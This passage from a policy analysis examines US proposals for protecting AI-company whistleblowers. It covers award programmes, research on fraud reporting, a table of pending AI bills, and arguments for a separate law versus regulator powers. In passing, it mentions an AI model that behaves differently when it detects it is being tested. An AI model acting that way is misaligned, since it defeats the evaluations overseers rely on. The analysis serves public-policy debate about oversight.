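When NHTSA calculates an award, it also excludes some of the money that a company agrees to spend. Hyundai and Kia accepted penalties nominally worth $210 million but paid only $81 million up front, and Kim received 30% of that $81 million. The companies had to spend another $56 million on safety improvements and would owe the remaining $73 million only if they broke the agreement. A law firm for whistleblowers argued that required safety spending should count towards awards, but NHTSA refused because the government does not collect that money.

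An AI regulator would face the same problem, perhaps more often. If an engineer exposed weak security, the best settlement might require the developer to spend $50 million on protecting its model weights and pay no fine. Under NHTSA's rules, the engineer would then receive no award.

### Do rewards expose or prevent fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The employee share is far below the 40% that Ganz and Koch give for whistleblowers, a figure they took from a 2018 law review article. The two figures probably cover different kinds of fraud, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the higher one.

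Dyck and colleagues also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who sues over fraud against the government can keep part of the money recovered. The comparison is only suggestive, because healthcare differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards and the study could count only frauds that had been discovered.

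In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person who came forward alleged that the company had responded by firing them, pushing them into quitting or greatly changing their responsibilities. These cases were large public scandals, so the rate may be lower for ordinary reports.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied cash rewards more directly by comparing False Claims Act cases in which whistleblowers had stronger or weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the cases and settled a larger share. If higher rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, both shares should have fallen.

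Their result is the best reason to think that an AI award programme could attract useful information as well as useless reports. But the lawsuits concerned false claims for government money, where investigators can compare a bill with what a company delivered. An official may find it much harder to judge a warning that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If the reported danger broke no law, the government would also recover no money to share with the whistleblower.

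In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee examined whether companies commit less fraud when their employees can earn awards for reporting it. They used companies that were already exposed to state laws with similar rewards before 2010 as a comparison group, because Dodd-Frank should have changed less for them. They estimated that Dodd-Frank reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at newly exposed companies by 12–22% relative to that group.

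A whistleblower programme that prevents violations may receive few tips about them, so a low number of awards in a given year is weak evidence that the programme is failing. Dodd-Frank introduced awards, confidentiality and stronger protection from retaliation together, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of cash awards. Unexposed fraud is also hard to measure, and companies affected by the 2008 financial crisis may have changed their accounting for other reasons.

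The study would be hard to repeat for frontier AI. Berger and Lee compared many listed companies, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. If one of them stopped hiding test results after Congress introduced awards, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the awards from that of new auditors, new managers or a recent scandal.

### What an AI award would be worth

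The securities model could work well in the withheld-test case if the fines were large. At S. 2938's minimum fine of $1 million a day, hiding a result for 100 days would cost a developer $100 million. If Congress added awards to the bill at the SEC's percentages, an employee who exposed the concealment would receive $10–30 million.

With smaller fines, the award might not compensate for the risk. A $2 million fine would earn the employee $200,000 to $600,000, so even the highest award would replace only about one year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. A fine of exactly $1 million would earn no award, because sanctions must exceed that amount.

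Large awards that grow with the fine could also tempt an employee to delay reporting. If a developer paid the minimum fine under S. 2938, someone who reported the violation after 10 days would qualify for at most $3 million, while someone who waited until day 100 could receive up to $30 million. The SEC discourages this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay. An AI programme would need a stricter rule, because a dangerous model could cause harm during those 90 days.

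If the danger broke no law, the award would be zero, however serious the danger was. Congress could pay a fixed sum when a report leads an official to suspend a model or require a safety measure, but neither the SEC's nor NHTSA's programme has tested that approach. The employee would still need protection from retaliation, since the company could fire them the day after they reported, and an official might take months to decide whether the information was useful.

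## The arguments for a separate law and for a regulator's power

The table shows what each proposal would do for an employee who makes a report and what officials could then do about the model. "State law only" means protection would depend on where the employee works.

| Proposal | Status | Whistleblower text | Protected reports and recipients | Power over models | Withheld test | Lawful danger |
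| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Outline, 2023 | None | None | License and audit developers | State law only | State law only |
| 2024 Senate framework and S. 5616 | Bill expired January 2025 | None | None | Prohibit release after a review | State law only; fines | State law only; office could prohibit release |
| S. 2938 | Introduced September 2025 | None | None | Test models, but not block a tested one | State law only; fines if the Department had requested the result | State law only; no power to stop release |
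| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In committee since May 2025 | Whole bill | Federal violations, security lapses, unanswered dangers; to employer, Congress, Attorney General or agencies | None | Protected if another federal law requires the test | Protected, but nobody has to act |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Section 113 | Federal violations; danger only on a contested reading; same recipients | Fines and extra audits | Protected; fines | Protection doubtful; CAISI could order an audit |
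| FRONTIER Act, original | Introduced July 2026 | None | None, though a channel accepts incident reports | Suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | State law only; fines for large developers | State law only; suspension possible |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary, November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Block dangerous models | Protection unconfirmed | Protection unconfirmed; release could be blocked |
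| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Test models and block release | Protection unconfirmed; evaluators could retest | Protection unconfirmed; release could be blocked |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Approve each release | Protection unconfirmed; approval could be refused | Protection unconfirmed; approval could be refused |
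| OpenAI blueprint | Company proposal, June 2026 | One sentence | Violations, incidents, safety failures, "severe risks"; to leadership, regulators or other authorities | Evaluate, but not block | Protected; remedy unspecified | Protected if the risk is "severe" |
| Anthropic draft | Leaked October 2026; under revision | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Ask a court to block a model | Protection unconfirmed | Protection unconfirmed; court order possible |

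Every pending bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors will then have to decide again whether to put whistleblower provisions in an oversight bill or in a separate one.

### What a regulator would add

If a regulator sets rules, employees can report violations of them. This is a good reason to have such rules, but a weaker reason to put whistleblower protections in the same statute, since Grassley's separate bill would also protect employees who report violations of those rules. Protections in a broader bill can be narrower than those in a separate law, as in the Great American AI Act, and can lose much of their value if the broader bill's safety duties expire.

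Expertise is a better argument for connecting whistleblower protections to a regulator. Bullock argues that the federal government cannot learn to regulate AI in days or even months, so it should start before it urgently needs the skill. An office that already licensed auditors and read safety frameworks could tell whether an engineer had found a serious weakness or only a known flaw in a test. The FBI or a congressional aide would first have to find an expert, and few experts outside the company would have used the model.

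A regulator could also act before a company punished anyone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule against silencing agreements in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Grassley's bill has no such penalty. An official with emergency powers could suspend a dangerous model, while winning a retaliation claim would do nothing about it.

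### If the office is weak

These advantages depend on a competent and willing regulator. The original FRONTIER Act authorised no money for its regulator. Bullock, who wants the Commerce Department to have more power over AI, acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

Bullock answers that Congress should create the legal powers anyway, because officials may become willing to use them after further evidence of danger. That is reasonable for a regulator, which can start slowly and improve. But an employee may get only one chance to report before losing access to the evidence, and an office that becomes effective in 2030 would be too late for someone fired in 2027.

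The executive branch can also dismantle its own offices. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyberattacks, and in January 2025 it dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecom companies. No statute had established the board, and a regulator created by Congress would be harder to abolish. But Congress has fewer ways to protect a regulator's leaders from political pressure since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision against removal protections for agency officials.

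A worker's right to sue is less vulnerable to a change of leadership than a regulator's power is. Both Grassley's bill and the Great American AI Act would let a worker take a stalled retaliation complaint to federal court. An administration that favoured an AI company could ignore an employee's warning but could not stop the employee from suing over being fired for it. Both also protect reports to several recipients, so an engineer who distrusted the Commerce Department could report to a congressional committee instead.

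A new office also takes time to open, but its statute could ban retaliation from the first day.

### How packages rank whistleblowers

Bundling also has a political risk, because negotiators can trade the whistleblower clause for something they want more. On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with three minimum demands for a federal AI framework: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), places whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots outside this minimum, among "other important measures" that "deserve Congress's attention".

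A senator could meet all three of the signatories' demands with a bill that did not mention whistleblowers, even though the signatories had good reasons to value insiders. They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as part of the case for a strong response from the Senate. ARI had criticised the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the five individual signatories, had risked his OpenAI equity to keep the right to speak.

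The groups behind the letter may still consider whistleblower protection important. Some may expect Congress to handle it in a separate bill, and Fisher Phillips reports that more than 20 public interest organisations called for Grassley's bill in June 2025. The letter's three demands would also help whistleblowers indirectly, because binding standards would create more violations to report and leaving state laws in force would preserve SB 53's protections. But under its own stated minimum, the coalition would have little reason to refuse if the Senate offered strong audits without a whistleblower section. In July, Obernolte and Trahan had already left their own draft's whistleblower section out of the FRONTIER Act.

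California's experience is more encouraging. In mid-2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) described SB 53 as a whistleblower bill. By the time it took effect, it also required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so whistleblower protection had survived as part of a larger deal. The final version still left out many employees, and Winshell attributes some of the narrowing to late amendments. Amendments can also narrow a separate bill, but its sponsors cannot drop whistleblower protection without abandoning the bill.

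### What a separate law could do by itself

Supporters of a separate law argue that it could pass sooner because it would require little of companies. Bullock and Arnold point out that Grassley's bill would not require a developer to run a test or delay a product, only to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report wrongdoing or danger. They say that two innovation-focused commentators, the venture capitalist Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball, had reacted favourably to similar bills. LawAI likewise found that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter AI bill, approved of SB 53.

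The argument that a separate law could pass sooner looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Bullock and Arnold wrote then that mandatory tests and audits had little chance in the near future, while Grassley's bill seemed as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. More than 18 months after its introduction, the bill is still in committee and has not received a vote, despite low opposition. Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None of those has passed either, so the separate bill may still pass first.

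A similar bill in Colorado, which would have protected workers who raised reasonable concerns about public safety or security, also failed. A House committee voted to advance it in March 2025, but it went no further. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, testified in favour of the bill and describes its failure in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025).

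A stronger argument for Grassley's bill is that it covers dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with online file sharing. It was unclear whether Napster was legal when it started in 1999, and the Supreme Court did not settle the legal position of some later services until 2005. An engineer worried about a model due for release in a week would have to report the danger before the courts could settle whether it was illegal.

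In Bullock and Arnold's AI example, tests show that a new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. SB 53 might not protect an employee who reported it, because the damage would be far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

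Congress could put the same words in a regulator's statute, so this advantage comes from how Grassley's bill is drafted, not from its being a separate law. The idea would not be new for private companies either. Bullock and Arnold note that federal law already protects railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions".

Only a separate law can make whistleblower protections independent of negotiations over other AI rules. Obernolte and Trahan had to agree on preemption, audits and penalties before anything in their package could pass. If such talks fail, employees lose the proposed protection too. Grassley's bill avoids the dispute over preemption. It lost some of that independence when its sponsors offered it as an amendment to the defence bill, which then ran into a dispute over the Iran war.

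The main objection is that a protected report may not reach anyone who can act on it, so an employee might keep the job but the company could still release the model. Alexander supports whistleblower protection but warns that, without regulation, individual employees would become "the only obstacle to AI's boundless growth", facing an industry that had already invested more than $100 billion.

Alexander also asks whether relying on whistleblowers reduces the pressure to regulate AI. Congress hasn't passed Grassley's bill, so nobody can yet tell. But its introduction hasn't stopped members from proposing much stronger oversight, and Hawley has sponsored both whistleblower and oversight bills.

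### Doing both, and in which order

Alexander concludes that an effective system would have "both whistleblower protections and clear regulation". William Saunders had asked the Senate for both in 2024. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for Grassley's bill, calls it a missing piece of an emerging system of AI governance, which implies that the other pieces matter too.

Bullock comes closest to arguing for a separate law first and a regulator's power later. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold wanted Congress to pass whistleblower protection while stronger tools were unavailable. They expected insiders to remain a key source of information however good the government's other sources became, and cited the SEC, which still pays for tips in a heavily regulated industry. A year later, Bullock called for a federal regulator and wanted a danger clause in the law that would create it.

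Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers soon. They argue that Congress waited for a crisis before protecting whistleblowers in finance, but that it can act before a catastrophe in AI because it already knows enough about how AI companies silence people.

Congress has often created a regulator before protecting whistleblowers in the industry it oversees. The NRC dates from a 1974 law, and Luskin dates whistleblower protection for nuclear workers to 1978. The FAA dates from a 1958 law, but Luskin dates protection for airline workers to 2000, more than 40 years later. If Congress passed Grassley's bill before giving a regulator power over AI, some employees would report dangers to officials who could do little about them, but employees could decide for themselves whether a report was worth the risk.

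Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, tried another way of separating less contentious measures from harder ones. His package combined whistleblower protection with measures on deepfakes, technical standards and research prizes. It avoided preemption and testing requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*. Obernolte backed it while preparing his own package. Lieu's approach would give whistleblower protection more political support without delaying it until there is a deal on a regulator.

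Congress could also use an existing regulator. On October 9, 2026, Trahan and Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Tom Kean introduced a bill to protect workers who disclose wrongdoing, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill would cover workers at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

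The FTC already has investigators, so AI employees would not have to wait for a new office to open. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the company publicly misrepresented its test results, which the FTC might treat as deception. If the company had told the truth and released the model anyway, the FTC would have a harder case, and the employee's report might not count as a report of wrongdoing. The bill suggests that Trahan remained interested in protecting whistleblowers after the FRONTIER Act left them out.

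### Secrets, leaks and unreliable reports

Companies have legitimate objections to both kinds of law. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. Grassley's bill reduces this risk by protecting only reports made inside the company or to government, and by requiring any danger reported to be substantial and specific. But it would not protect an employee who went to a journalist after officials had ignored the warning.

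Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure as a last resort, but this would weaken the safeguard because competitors would also see what was disclosed. Congress could protect a public warning that a danger exists without protecting the publication of code or model weights. An employee can usually explain that a company ignored a failed test without revealing how it trained the model.

Some reports would be dangerous even if no competitor saw them. An engineer's report explaining exactly how to bypass a model's biological safeguards, for example, would also be a set of instructions for doing it. Grassley's bill would protect the engineer for sending this report to any member of Congress, but few congressional offices could store it safely. A regulator with secure systems and staff with security clearances would be a much better recipient, though its collection of reports would also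 attract hackers. Without a regulator, Congress could still designate an existing secure office to receive technical details and protect employees who first give another official a general warning.

Employees will also make mistakes. They may see one alarming test result and not know that colleagues have already fixed the problem. Whistleblower laws usually address this by protecting only employees whose beliefs were reasonable given what they knew. Requiring certainty would discourage accurate reports too, because one engineer rarely sees all the evidence.

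Mistaken reports would harm companies more if a regulator had strong powers. Under Grassley's bill alone, an official could read a mistaken report and do nothing. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the same report might contribute to an order suspending a model for up to 45 days. As safeguards, the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to find an imminent catastrophic risk and would let the company ask for a hearing. An official could also check the report with the company's safety staff before issuing an order, if this would not expose the whistleblower.

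Some employees may report to protect their jobs. Suppose an engineer receives two poor performance reviews, expects to be fired, and sends a safety complaint to the government. The company fires the engineer nine days later. Under Grassley's bill, the timing would help the engineer's case, but the company could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway, and the reviews written before the complaint would be good evidence of that.

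The 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues propose would make this tactic more attractive, because the company would start at a disadvantage. The presumption would also help honest employees whose managers invent a reason for firing them. Courts would have to use the company's records to tell honest complaints from tactical ones, but an official investigating the danger would not need to. If the engineer's complaint reveals a hidden test result, the official can use it whatever the engineer's motive was.
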